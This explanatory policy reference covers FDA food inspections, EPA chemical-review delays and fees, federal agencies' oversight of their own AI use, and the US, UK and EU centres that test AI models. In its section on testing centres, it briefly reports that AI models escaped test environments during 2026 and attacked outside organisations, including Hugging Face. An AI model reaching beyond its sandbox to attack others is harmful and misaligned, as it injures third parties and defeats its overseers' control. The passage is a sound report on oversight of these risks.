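FDA carried out the law mainly through nine rules issued between 2015 and 2022. One requires food factories to write and follow a safety plan, another sets standards for growing and packing produce, and a third makes importers verify that their foreign suppliers meet US standards. The law modernised FDA's part of the system but did not change the meat and poultry acts.

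By May 2025 FDA had completed 41 of the law's 46 key requirements, according to GAO's *Food Safety* (2026). Two of the other five were due in January 2012. FDA had only drafted one, guidance on preventing deliberate contamination, and had not started the other, an update of its advice to farmers on growing produce safely. The existing advice was more than 25 years old. FDA officials cited competing priorities, including the pandemic and the agency's own reorganisation. Of 17 industry, consumer and regulators' groups that GAO interviewed, 12 said FDA had taken too long and 13 wanted more guidance. The groups were not a representative sample, but the complaints came from several kinds of group.

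The longest delay is in tracing, which investigators use to find out where food came from when people fall ill. The law required FDA to build a system for this. In 2022, FDA issued a rule requiring companies to keep extra records on certain foods from January 2026. It then announced that it planned to postpone the date to July 2028, more than 17 years after the law passed, and expected to finish its own tracing system by then.

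FDA doesn't know how much illness the nine rules have prevented. It mostly tracks whether companies comply with three of them, for example by counting how many inspected facilities have a written safety plan. In October 2024 FDA created an office to measure results, but the job cuts that the Department of Health and Human Services announced in March 2025 included key staff from that office, and by May it no longer existed.

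### Inspection targets FDA cannot reach

The 2011 law set an annual target for inspecting foreign food facilities, which rose to 19,200 inspections in 2016. FDA interprets the law as requiring that number every year since. According to GAO's *FDA Food Safety Inspections* (January 2025), FDA averaged 917 inspections a year from fiscal 2018 to 2023. The pandemic explains part of the shortfall, since FDA did only 64 inspections in fiscal 2021, but even in its best year FDA met only 9 percent of the target.

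FDA told GAO that a foreign inspection costs about $38,700 on average and that about 125,000 foreign facilities were subject to inspection. The table uses those figures to estimate what each level of inspection would cost and how long FDA would take to visit every facility once. In practice, FDA visits riskier facilities first and would never reach some of the others.

| Level of foreign inspection | Inspections a year | Approximate annual cost | Years to visit every facility once |
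|---|---|---|---|
| Average, fiscal 2018 to 2023 | 917 | $35 million | 136 |
| Best year, fiscal 2019 | 1,727 | $67 million | 72 |
| FDA's own estimate of the best number, 2023 | 4,695 | $182 million | 27 |
| Target under the 2011 law | 19,200 | $743 million | 6.5 |

FDA officials consider the legal target of 19,200 foreign inspections unrealistic. In 2015 GAO recommended that FDA work out how many were enough and, if the number differed from the target, ask Congress to change the law. FDA took until May 2023 to arrive at 4,695, a number that assumed its other safety programmes would continue. It did not send the analysis to Congress or use the number in its planning, because it lacked the staff to carry out 4,695 inspections either. In August 2024 it told GAO that it would do nothing more about the recommendation.

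The law sets a target that nobody expects FDA to meet, and FDA plans for the number of inspections it can manage, which was 1,008 in fiscal 2024. Sending Congress the lower figure would have made it choose between paying for about five times as many inspections and accepting fewer than FDA thought best. The present target gives Congress no useful measure of how far FDA falls short.

Money alone would not solve this quickly. In July 2024 FDA had 432 food investigators, 90 percent of the number it was allowed. Nearly a quarter of them were eligible to retire, and a new investigator takes about two years to train. Only 20 worked full time on foreign inspections. They did about 35 percent of those inspections, roughly 18 each a year, and domestic investigators did the rest on trips abroad. At that rate, FDA would need about 270 full-time foreign investigators to reach 4,695 inspections and nearly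 1,100 to reach 19,200, more than twice its entire force of food investigators.

FDA nearly met its domestic inspection targets in fiscal 2018 and 2019. Then the pandemic stopped most inspections, and the share of high-risk facilities that FDA failed to inspect on time rose from 7 percent in fiscal 2019 to 49 percent in 2021. For other facilities, the share reached 74 percent. FDA was still working through the backlog in August 2024.

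The domestic totals also overstate how many inspections FDA does. Nearly a third of the inspections it counted towards its targets were only attempts, in which the investigator found, for example, that the plant was not operating that day or had gone out of business. These visits help FDA keep its list of facilities accurate, but investigators do not check any food during them.

States carry out some inspections for FDA under contract. Four senators worried that FDA's plans to cut its funding for state and local food safety programmes would worsen the inspection shortfall, according to FoodNavigator-USA's *GAO and senators slam FDA food inspection shortfalls* (2025).

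FDA has a similar shortage of people to inspect foreign drug factories, which make many of the medicines Americans take. GAO listed FDA's oversight of medical products in 2009, and in 2025 it rated leadership commitment as met and the other four criteria as partially met. FDA stopped all but its most critical inspections in March 2020 and began resuming normal foreign inspections two years later, but many vacancies among drug investigators have kept it from returning to its earlier pace. Investigators leave at a higher rate than any other FDA staff, and the agency has long struggled to recruit them for its offices in China and India. GAO recommended that FDA find out why investigators leave and act on the causes. FDA has written a workforce plan and is testing unannounced inspections, but neither will add many visits until it keeps more investigators.

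### Why food safety still has no leader

In March 2009 President Obama set up the Food Safety Working Group to coordinate the agencies and set common goals. It has not met since 2011. No law required it to continue, so later officials could let it lapse. GAO has suggested that Congress write the group into law, as it did with the office of the National Cyber Director.

GAO also wants a national food safety strategy that names a leader, sets goals and estimates the resources the agencies need. The White House could write one without new legislation, but OMB officials told GAO they did not plan to. They and senior officials at the food agencies said that cooperation had become consistent and was improving. GAO accepted that the agencies had improved in specific areas but said they had not dealt with the division of responsibility.

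This disagreement largely explains the ratings. In 2025 food safety partially met the criteria for leadership commitment, capacity and demonstrated progress, and did not meet those for an action plan and monitoring. The last two depend on a government-wide plan, and FDA cannot write one for the Agriculture Department. In October 2024 FDA merged the work of three of its offices into one food programme, which it could do because its commissioner had authority over all three. Only the president can direct all 15 agencies.

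A single food safety agency would be a more direct solution. In July 2024, members of the House and Senate introduced bills to create a Federal Food Administration, which would have taken over this work from other agencies. Neither bill advanced, and by January 2025 nobody had introduced a similar bill in the new Congress.

The bills had only about five months before that Congress ended, but a merger would have faced other obstacles. It would take staff and money from existing departments, and probably work from the congressional committees that oversee them, in return for benefits that nobody can yet measure. It would also leave the old laws in force unless Congress changed them. The new agency would still have to inspect every carcass and 19,200 foreign facilities a year, with the same investigators. GAO's latest list of actions for Congress does not include a merger. GAO says instead that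 if the weaknesses persist, Congress may wish to commission a study of other ways to organise the system.

A strategy therefore looks like the better first step. It would cost little and might show whether the larger problem is divided responsibility or a shortage of inspectors. Either way, OMB would have to change its position or Congress would have to overrule it.

### The duty to review every new chemical

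As originally passed in 1976, the Toxic Substances Control Act did not require EPA to make a formal decision on every new chemical before a company started production. EPA could choose which ones to examine closely, and it concentrated on those most likely to be dangerous. It also knew too little about many chemicals already in use to limit people's exposure to them, which is why GAO listed the area in 2009.

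In June 2016 Congress amended the law. EPA now has to decide whether each new chemical presents an unreasonable risk before anyone can manufacture it. It generally has 90 days to decide, the same limit as before, although it has to do much more in that time. Congress also gave EPA more power to demand information, and it set deadlines for evaluating chemicals already on the market.

GAO published EPA's figures for 1,163 reviews that it completed between 2017 and mid-May 2022.

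| Year EPA finished the review | Within 90 days | 91 to 180 days | 181 days or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 7% | 40% | 53% |
| 2018 | 3% | 8% | 89% |
| 2019 | 14% | 17% | 69% |
| 2020 | 8% | 22% | about 70% |
| 2021 | 6% | 24% | 71% |
| 2022, to mid-May | 0% | 10% | 90% |

The table sorts reviews by the year EPA finished them, so a year looks worse if staff cleared many old cases than if they left those cases waiting. That may account for some of the 90 percent in 2022, but it cannot account for the whole record, because EPA finished fewer than 15 percent of its reviews on time in every year.

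EPA's website gives the number of reviews it has received and completed but not how long they took. Chemical makers and Congress cannot easily tell from this whether reviews have become faster since 2022. EPA already has the dates, so publishing the times would take little effort.

### Staff and fees

EPA's budget for reviewing chemicals hardly changed when its duties grew. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Fees to Administer Title I of the Toxic Substances Control Act* (2026), EPA gave its chemical review programme $58.6 million in fiscal 2014, before the reform, and an average of $59.7 million a year from 2016 to 2022. In 2018 EPA estimated that the main duties under the amended law would cost $80.2 million a year. Fees from chemical companies were supposed to cover the remaining $20 million or so.

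The fees fell far short in most years. From fiscal 2019 to 2024, EPA collected between $2.7 million and $5.5 million a year, except in 2021, when it collected $28.6 million. The six-year total was at most $56 million, less than half of what EPA had expected. Fees were high in 2021 because EPA had started a group of evaluations of existing chemicals, which bring in much larger fees than reviews of new ones. Fee income therefore varies widely from year to year, but EPA has to pay its scientists every year.

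The budget has grown since then, to $96.4 million in fiscal 2025, but EPA's estimate of the annual cost has grown faster, to $146.8 million. The gap before fees has widened from about $20 million to about $50 million. In 2024 EPA raised the standard fee for a new chemical from $16,000 to $37,000. It also raised the fee that manufacturers share for an evaluation EPA starts, from $1.35 million to $4.29 million. It still expected to collect only $4.8 million in fees in fiscal 2025.

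Managers in EPA's new chemicals division told GAO they lacked the expertise and resources even to work out what further evidence they needed about their own programme. The agency's head of chemical safety testified in January 2024 that the division would keep struggling as long as its budget was so tight.

A separate EPA research programme, which assesses how chemicals harm health, has a similar problem. Its parent programme's budget has stayed at about $45 million since fiscal 2009, so it has shrunk after inflation. In 2022 EPA offices asked for assessments of 43 chemicals, and the programme turned down 27 for lack of staff. It finishes one or two of its main assessments a year. Its staff calculated in 2023 that they needed 26 more people, but EPA's leaders had not responded by the 2025 update.

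GAO rated all five criteria as partially met in 2025. Leadership commitment is the hardest to judge. EPA's leaders had asked Congress every year for more money for the 2016 law. For fiscal 2023 they requested $124.2 million, and the final figure was $91.2 million. But they had not examined the research programme's staffing needs, which they could have done without Congress.

The Congressional Research Service warns that extra funding would not necessarily speed up EPA's reviews, especially of chemicals that people encounter in many complicated ways. EPA could test this by reporting review times separately for simple and complex cases. If the simple ones were also late, a staff shortage would be the likelier cause. If only the complex ones were late, Congress might need to allow more time for them.

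### The fee deadline in 2026

EPA's authority to charge fees under the law was due to expire on 30 September 2026. The agency had expected $26.2 million in fees that fiscal year, mostly from a new group of evaluations. But by mid-2026 it had lost the chance to collect from the makers of five chemicals before the deadline, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026). The law firm's *Mark Duvall Quoted in Inside TSCA Regarding EPA’s Expiring Fee Authority* reported that one of its partners linked the problem to EPA's delay in publishing the final scope of the evaluations. Five evaluations at $4.29 million each come to about $21 million, nearly the whole increase EPA had expected over 2025. If a staff shortage caused the delay, it also cost EPA money that could have paid for staff.

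Early in 2026, House and Senate committees drafted bills that would have renewed the fees for about ten years and changed the law. The House draft would have altered how EPA evaluates and regulates existing chemicals, while the Senate's more modest draft focused on speeding up reviews of new ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition* (2026). With the midterm elections approaching, Congress postponed the changes. A stopgap spending law that President Trump signed on 2 September extended the fee authority only until 11 December, according to Bergeson's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026).

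The Environmental Law Institute's *TSCA Legislative Action in 2026* (2026) describes broad agreement that EPA needs enough money and that Congress should renew the fees in some form. Disputes over other changes have probably delayed the renewal, because the fee deadline is one of the few occasions when Congress has to reopen the law. Democrats won control of both chambers in November (Aidala, 2026, *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*), so the committees that wrote the drafts will have new leaders in January.

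### What industry and EPA say about slow reviews

Chemical companies want faster decisions. In September 2025, more than 100 industry groups asked Congress for timely reviews and stronger scientific standards, according to Chemical Processing's *Industry Coalition Pushes for TSCA Changes as EPA Fee Authority Nears Expiration* (2025). SmartBrief's *TSCA at 10* interviews the head of the American Chemistry Council, the industry's main trade association, and describes reviews as stalled and development as moving overseas, often to places with weaker environmental rules. The Senate committee's summary of its draft bill calls the process "both uncertain and costly", as quoted in Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate Committee Examines Draft TSCA Legislation, Focusing on New Chemical Review* (2026).

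The companies' best argument is that many new chemicals are meant to be less toxic than those they replace, so a late approval can keep a more dangerous chemical in use. But manufacturers also object to higher fees, which they say discourage innovation by making new chemicals more expensive to bring to market. EPA accepts that it generally receives fewer applications when fees are higher. If companies do not pay for faster reviews, taxpayers have to, or EPA has to do less work on each chemical.

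EPA says the 2016 law greatly increased its workload and Congress has not provided the money to match. The budget figures support this, at least up to 2022, but a lack of money does not excuse EPA's poor planning. GAO found that the new chemicals division still had only a draft strategic plan and had not followed key practices for setting priorities and measuring its results.

Some environmental groups think EPA approves chemicals too easily. In August 2026 two organisations asked a federal appeals court to review EPA's approval of two new chemicals for making semiconductors (Bergeson, 2026, *NGOs Challenge EPA Approval of Two New Chemicals*). One lawsuit does not prove that EPA's reviews are weak, but it does mean that EPA cannot satisfy everyone by moving faster, since a hurried decision may be harder to defend in court.

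### Who pays when oversight is weak

A company cannot sell a new chemical until EPA decides, so a late review costs it money immediately, and it can count the lost sales. A chemical already on the market usually stays there while EPA evaluates it, so a late evaluation mostly harms the workers and customers exposed to it, who may fall ill years later and never learn why.

This difference affects which delays get attention. Chemical makers have a trade association that can press Congress about late reviews, and the Senate draft focused on those reviews. People whose health depends on the evaluation of an older chemical are harder to organise because most do not know they are affected.

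Unlike meat and poultry companies, food companies that FDA oversees do not need an inspection before they sell, so an overdue inspection does not stop production. If something goes wrong, consumers bear most of the harm through illness and medical bills, although the company also pays for a recall. These food companies therefore have less reason than chemical companies to lobby for more government reviewers. They complained to GAO more about missing guidance, which one group said made businesses reluctant to invest in safety technology and training.

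When companies need approval before they can sell a product, they have as much reason to ask for easier reviews as to support a well-staffed regulator. Congress could encourage them to support staffing by funding enough reviewers to meet the deadline and requiring EPA to publish how long reviews take. It could also tie the deadline to the budget, so that a budget cut automatically lengthened the time allowed. Companies would then know in advance how much longer reviews could take after a cut, and would have more reason to oppose it.

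## How federal agencies oversee their own use of AI

A federal agency that wants to use an AI tool decides for itself how risky the tool is and checks whether it works, whereas chemical companies have to wait for EPA's decision. OMB writes the rules for this process, and GAO audits some of the results.

The rules described here cover the government's own use of AI, not the companies that develop it. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counted 94 current government-wide AI requirements from laws, executive orders and OMB guidance. Most of the oversight depends on public inventories, chief AI officers and OMB's rules for "high-impact" uses.

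### What agencies have to do

President Trump first required federal agencies to inventory their uses of AI in a December 2020 executive order, and Congress wrote the requirement into law two years later. Each agency must update its inventory at least once a year, send it to OMB and publish a version. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt.

Since 2024, each agency has had to appoint a chief AI officer. At the largest agencies, this officer is vice-chair of an AI board led by the deputy secretary. The officer must both promote AI within the agency and make sure staff follow the rules on risk. These jobs can conflict, because an officer who stops a risky tool also slows the adoption that OMB has asked for.

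OMB's strictest rules apply when an AI tool's output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety, such as whether they get a job, a loan or a government service. Before using such a tool, the agency must test it and write an impact assessment, which someone who did not help develop the tool must review. The agency must then monitor the tool, train its operators and, where appropriate, let people affected by a decision ask for a human review. An agency that cannot meet these minimum practices must stop using the tool unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. Intelligence agencies are exempt from the minimum practices, and the rules do not cover AI in national security systems.

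### How the rules changed in 2025

Young (2024) set out the first version of these rules as director of OMB in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*. On 3 April 2025, OMB replaced it with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). In a White House (2025) statement, Greg Barbaccia of the federal chief information officer's office blamed agencies' slow adoption of AI largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes".

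Most of the structure stayed in place. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* traces the inventories and the risk-based approach back to the first Trump administration. The table shows the main differences.

| | 2024 memo | 2025 memo |
|---|---|---|
| Name for the riskiest uses | "Safety-impacting" or "rights-impacting" | "High-impact" |
| Deadline for the minimum practices | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |
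| Who can exempt a use that OMB presumes to be high-impact | Only the chief AI officer, after a written risk assessment | An appropriate official, who notifies the chief AI officer in writing |
| When OMB learns of the exemption | Within 30 days | If it asks |
| Pilot projects | No separate exemption | Exempt if they are small and short and the chief AI officer approves |
| Human review of tools in use | At least once a year | Periodically, where feasible |

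The 2025 memo also dropped an explicit requirement to check whether a tool performs worse for some demographic groups, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain*. But the memo requires the person who accepts the risk to sign the impact assessment, which may improve accountability more than a longer form would.

The change in who can exempt a use is probably the most important, because an exempt tool does not have to meet any of the minimum practices. The official who grants the exemption may also be the one who wants the tool. Agencies still have to publish a summary of each exemption, but OMB no longer receives the evidence automatically.

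In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management told agencies that AI which supports the evaluation of job applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). OMB's definition of high-impact AI covers access to employment, so the classification depends largely on whether the AI is a "principal basis" for the decision. If a tool ranks 500 applicants and a recruiter reads only the top 20, the tool has effectively rejected the other 480. Under OMB's memo, a use can be high-impact even when a person makes the final decision.

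Other guidance from 2026 could make AI use harder to audit. The National Archives told agencies in August that using AI does not automatically create a federal record, as Graham reported in *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* (2026). Under its *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, an AI's answer may become a record if, for example, the agency relies on it in a decision. Agencies can destroy some of these records as soon as they no longer need them. Keeping every prompt would be wasteful, but an auditor may struggle to find out how a tool influenced a decision.

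Trump pressed national security agencies in June to move faster on AI, according to DiMolfetta's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). Many of their systems are outside OMB's rules.

### What the inventories leave out

In December 2023 GAO reported that agencies had listed about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI, but that some of the data was incomplete or inaccurate. It made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies, which had carried out only four by July 2025. OMB was partly responsible for the slow start because it had not issued guidance that the law required, so agencies could not plan how to comply.

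The Small Business Administration published its first inventory in March 2026, more than five years after the executive order. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that agency officials could not say why earlier inventories were missing, citing a lack of documentation and turnover among the staff responsible.

The agency had paused all its AI use in March 2025 to review its compliance with new executive orders. A year later it was running only seven pilot or pre-pilot projects, so few risky uses were probably going unreported then because of the late inventory. But OMB collects the inventories and could have noticed the gap long before GAO did. The agency agreed to set up procedures for future inventories, and GAO's recommendation is still open.

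The Department of Homeland Security did better on documentation. GAO found in February 2026 that the department's latest inventory contained the required information. That finding did not cover how well the tools worked, and the inventory includes little information about their performance.

One inventory entry describes Mobile Fortify, an app that immigration officers use to check faces, fingerprints and identity documents against government databases. Immigration and Customs Enforcement stated that it does not own, train, test or evaluate the underlying models, which are part of systems run by another agency in the department. The entry adds that "sufficient monitoring protocols have been established" but gives no results. If officers scanned 100,000 people, an error rate of 0.1 percent would mean 100 wrong results, and a rate of 2 percent would mean 2,000. Readers cannot tell from the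 inventory which rate is closer to the real one. Publishing the error rate would do little to help people evade the tool, though publishing too much detail about how it works could.

The department exempted another immigration tool, ELITE, which extracts addresses from records such as warrants. OMB's rules presume that such tools are high-impact, but the department decided ELITE was not. The department says officers check the leads before they act. EconoTimes reported that the department's inspector general had earlier found 66 uses of AI that the department left out of its public inventory without formal justification.

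### Lessons that agencies did not collect

Agencies more than doubled their use of AI from 2023 to 2024, according to the federal chief information officer. Some of that increase may reflect better reporting, since the 2023 inventories were incomplete.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) covers 13 AI purchases at the Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs departments and the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government. Auditors reviewed 44 contracts and agreements and interviewed officials, but the 13 purchases were not a representative sample. None of the four agencies systematically collected lessons from its purchases, because agency policies did not require it.

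The Department of Veterans Affairs dropped a tool in January 2023 that searched veterans' survey answers for signs of suicidal thoughts. Officials had decided that it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify the cost. They did not write down what they had learned, although the department was buying other AI tools for suicide prevention. FEMA found that a tool for assessing disaster damage from aerial images had trouble distinguishing types of dwellings. The agency told the supplier but kept no record for other FEMA staff who might use the same contract.

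Officials at all the agencies said they had to work out for themselves how to buy AI. Some of what they learned would have been useful to others. Officials on Maven, a military project that finds potential targets in images, found that their early contracts lacked the requirements needed to hold suppliers accountable, so they added more to later contracts. FEMA staff bought another tool through an existing contract to save time, then found that they could not require the supplier to test it after the purchase.

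The auditors also spoke to the Commerce Department, and officials at all five agencies reported a shortage of technical experts. Testing is hard even for experts because, according to officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of Commerce, well-defined universal tests for AI do not exist yet. OMB requires agencies to test high-impact tools before using them, so without universal tests, each agency has to decide what counts as adequate testing.

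All four agencies accepted GAO's recommendation to collect lessons and share them. Homeland Security planned to update its guidance by July 2026.

### The Defense Department

The Defense Department reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026. Its officials thought the true number was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*. The department's Responsible AI programme is meant to make its systems safe and trustworthy.

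GAO surveyed ten parts of the department in the summer of 2025 for its October 2026 report, *Artificial Intelligence*, and asked each about one use of AI. Seven said someone would continuously monitor the system's output, and three did not know. Four said no requirements for their system matched the department's Responsible AI principles. GAO cautioned that ten cases cannot represent the whole department.

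The department's central coordination has clearer weaknesses. Its coordinating council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials in four parts of the department said they had problems during that time that the council could have helped with, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). The council is meeting again but still has no charter that sets out its members' roles or how often it meets. Without one, it could stop meeting for good, as the Food Safety Working Group did.

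In 2023 the Defense Department authorised ten posts for the office that runs the programme. Only three were filled in February 2026, as Oliverio reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the others during a reorganisation. Under that reorganisation, the department's AI chief reports to an under secretary instead of the deputy secretary. The department's January 2026 strategy calls for an "AI first" force, so the department's use of AI will probably grow faster than its oversight.

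GAO had raised similar problems before. An earlier report found that officials had not yet settled who should do what when parts of the department work together on AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that the department could not fully identify its AI workforce, so it could not forecast how many people it would need.

The department agreed in October to write a charter and address the staff shortage. But GAO also asked Congress to consider ordering it to carry out the earlier recommendations on cooperation and staffing, which were still open in May 2026. As with the department's supply chains, an order would probably be more useful if it set measurable goals, such as a number of posts to fill by a set date.

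### Rating this oversight on GAO's criteria

The ratings below use GAO's five removal criteria but are this reference's own judgement, not GAO's.

| Criterion | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership commitment | Partially met | Two administrations have kept the inventories and chief AI officers, but OMB officials declined to meet GAO for its 2025 study, and the Defense Department moved its AI chief down a level |
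| Capacity | Partially met | The General Services Administration tests leading models for a platform that other agencies can use, but agencies lack experts |
| Action plan | Partially met | Agencies must publish AI strategies and plans for complying with OMB's rules, but the Defense Department had not finished 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan by April 2026 |
| Monitoring | Not met | Agencies can report that they monitor a tool without giving results, and OMB sees the evidence for exemptions only if it asks |
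| Demonstrated progress | Partially met | More agencies publish inventories, but there is little evidence that high-impact tools have become more accurate or less harmful |

Capacity was the hardest criterion to rate. On its own, the Defense Department would deserve "not met", and Veterans Affairs officials told GAO that they struggled to hire AI staff and comply with federal AI policy. But agencies have taken some steps, such as training staff and sharing tools.

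Monitoring gets the lowest rating because GAO's criterion calls for an independent check on whether fixes work, and the reviewer of an impact assessment works for the agency that wants to use the tool. An agency's inspector general could instead retest a random sample of its high-impact tools each year and publish the error rates. This would require technical staff, but far fewer than retesting every tool.

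### Are the rules too new to judge?

These ratings may be premature. Agencies had until April 2026 to document the minimum practices, and GAO collected much of its evidence before then. It surveyed the Defense Department in 2025, and its findings on purchases cover policies in effect in September 2025. The National Archives still calls agencies' use of AI "relatively new".

Detailed rules could also become outdated quickly. An official at the General Services Administration compared today's AI market to the early 2000s, when many search engines competed and Google did not yet dominate. Slow approval also delays useful tools, including some that help doctors detect seizures or help agencies find damage after a disaster.

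The rules are new enough to excuse unfinished impact assessments, but that does not explain the older failures. The inventory requirement dates from 2020, the Defense Department's council from 2021 and its ten posts from 2023. Homeland Security updated its inventory in June 2026, two months after OMB's deadline, and still gave no performance results for Mobile Fortify.

OMB has also replaced its rules and given agencies a later deadline. The first deadline for the minimum practices was December 2024, and the second was April 2026. The law requires the inventories, but the details of the minimum practices are in an OMB memo, so another administration could rewrite them and set another deadline. If an agency has 50 AI tools today and the number doubles every year, it would have 200 to check after a two-year delay.

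### GAO's own preparations

GAO plans to examine the use and oversight of AI under its strategic plan for 2027 to 2032, according to Will (2026) in *GAO to monitor government AI use, hire AI experts in coming years*. It also wants to hire specialists in AI, data science and cybersecurity faster. This will be difficult because its workforce is shrinking, and its IT unit has already lost many people.

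GAO's *AI Strategy* (2026), published in August, covers how the office uses AI and trains the staff who audit other agencies' AI. GAO restored the post of chief technology officer in June. It rates its data and infrastructure for AI as "foundational", the lowest of three levels, and the other four parts of its strategy as "developing", the middle level. OMB's rules do not apply to GAO, but GAO promises to follow the standards it applies to the agencies it audits. It publishes its own AI inventory and plans to develop measures of its results before updating the strategy in 2027.

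With more specialists, GAO could judge the quality of an agency's tests as well as check whether the agency had filled in its inventory. The specialists would need the test data, which agencies might withhold, as some withheld information from the DOGE audit.

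## Government centres that test AI models in the United States, Britain and the EU

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, is the main US body that examines developers' models, while OMB's rules cover agencies' own use of AI. CAISI's counterparts are Britain's AI Security Institute and the EU's AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The AI Office can fine a developer for refusing to cooperate, while CAISI and the British institute depend on developers' consent.

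The centres' work became more urgent in the summer of 2026, when AI models attacked outside organisations during tests. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

### CAISI's names and directors

The Biden administration announced CAISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and placed it in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Leading AI companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it and to follow the administration's guidelines on testing and transparency reports. In late 2024 the institute and its British counterpart tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release.

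The Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI.

CAISI has changed directors more often than it has changed its name. In April 2026 a new director lost the job within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Arvind Raman was to take over (Mullick, 2026, *Indian American Arvind Raman named Trump's AI safety chief*). In November CAISI still had no permanent leader, and the head of NIST was also its acting director (Associated Press, 2026, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News).

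### Money and the bill in Congress

Congress appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI for fiscal 2026, about an eighth of the British institute's annual budget. If a technical expert costs $300,000 a year in pay and overheads, $10 million would pay for 33 of them and leave almost nothing for computing or secure buildings.

On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill to write the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year for it from fiscal 2027 to 2032. The bill's sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, called that amount "insufficient" for all the centre would have to do, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He offered one amendment to raise the authorisation to $100 million and another to remove a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire, but withdrew both, saying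 the right numbers were not yet clear. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favoured more money but did not want to endanger the bill.

An authorisation only permits spending. The committees that write the annual spending bills would still decide how much CAISI received, so even the $100 million would not have been guaranteed.

Writing CAISI into law might help it more than the extra $10 million. The administration can rename, move or close an office that no statute requires, much as later officials let the Food Safety Working Group lapse. But a statute would not guarantee CAISI a permanent leader, as the run of acting directors at the cybersecurity agency CISA shows.

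After the committee's vote, the bill still had to pass the full House and the Senate. In November CAISI's allocation was still $10 million, and it did not have the name the bill would give it, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. If the bill has not become law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a Congress with Democratic majorities. Obernolte is also working with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on a broader draft that includes the same provision.

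OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. Companies rarely lobby for better funding for their examiners, and chemical makers have resisted higher fees for EPA's reviews. But EPA can keep a new chemical off the market, while CAISI cannot do the same with a model. OpenAI's support would mean more if it extended to a centre that could delay a release.

### Reporting to the White House

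Around April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage CAISI. They were Michael Kratsios, who heads the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), the news site The Information reported in October that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked CAISI's officials to report informally to a White House office.

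In explanation, a White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to the people who decide AI policy. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISI, and instead pointed to the president's new Super Intelligence Force and a report on risks that he had commissioned from his science advisers.

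The explanation is plausible, because many agencies have a stake in AI and the Year 2000 repairs went better once John Koskinen was coordinating them for the president. Supporters of the move also think it could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. But Koskinen was clearly in charge, whereas Lutnick, Kratsios and Cairncross now share responsibility for CAISI. In October Trump also made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his "AI czar" to coordinate federal AI policy.

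Critics worry that the White House could alter or suppress CAISI's findings to please the industry. No evidence has emerged that it has done so, but outsiders would struggle to notice, because CAISI has stopped publishing its research. Members of Congress began asking in August why its reports on AI safety had suddenly stopped.

In July the British institute published an assessment, done jointly with CAISI, that found the Chinese model Kimi K3 trailed the leading US closed models in cyber capability. The US administration had little reason to hide that finding, so a report that a major American model was unsafe would be a better test of CAISI's independence.

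CAISI could report to the White House and still release each test result within, say, 30 days of a model's launch, leaving out details that would help attackers. Publishing the results would also make the administration's voluntary approach easier to judge. In September Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, but by November his administration had not said how it would check whether they were doing it.

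### The UK AI Security Institute

The British government founded what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023, and it has grown much larger than CAISI. Its technical team had just over 30 researchers in May 2024. In 2026 the institute listed more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year in funding, and priority access to public computing resources worth over £1.5 billion. It also gives grants to outside researchers.

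Britain's AI Security Institute is legally a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, not a regulator. It cannot make a company hand over a model or postpone a launch. In 2025 it described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "ongoing voluntary collaborations".

Developers nevertheless let the AI Security Institute test leading models before release, and it has also attacked some companies' internal monitoring systems to check how well they work. By the end of 2025 it had studied more than 30 frontier systems. Companies have reason to agree because they get expert testing and help with their safeguards.

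Britain's AI Security Institute tests models by invitation, so it has a reason to avoid offending the companies that make them. Some of its leaders know the industry well. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead a team at OpenAI and also advises the prime minister on AI, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, is a technology investor.
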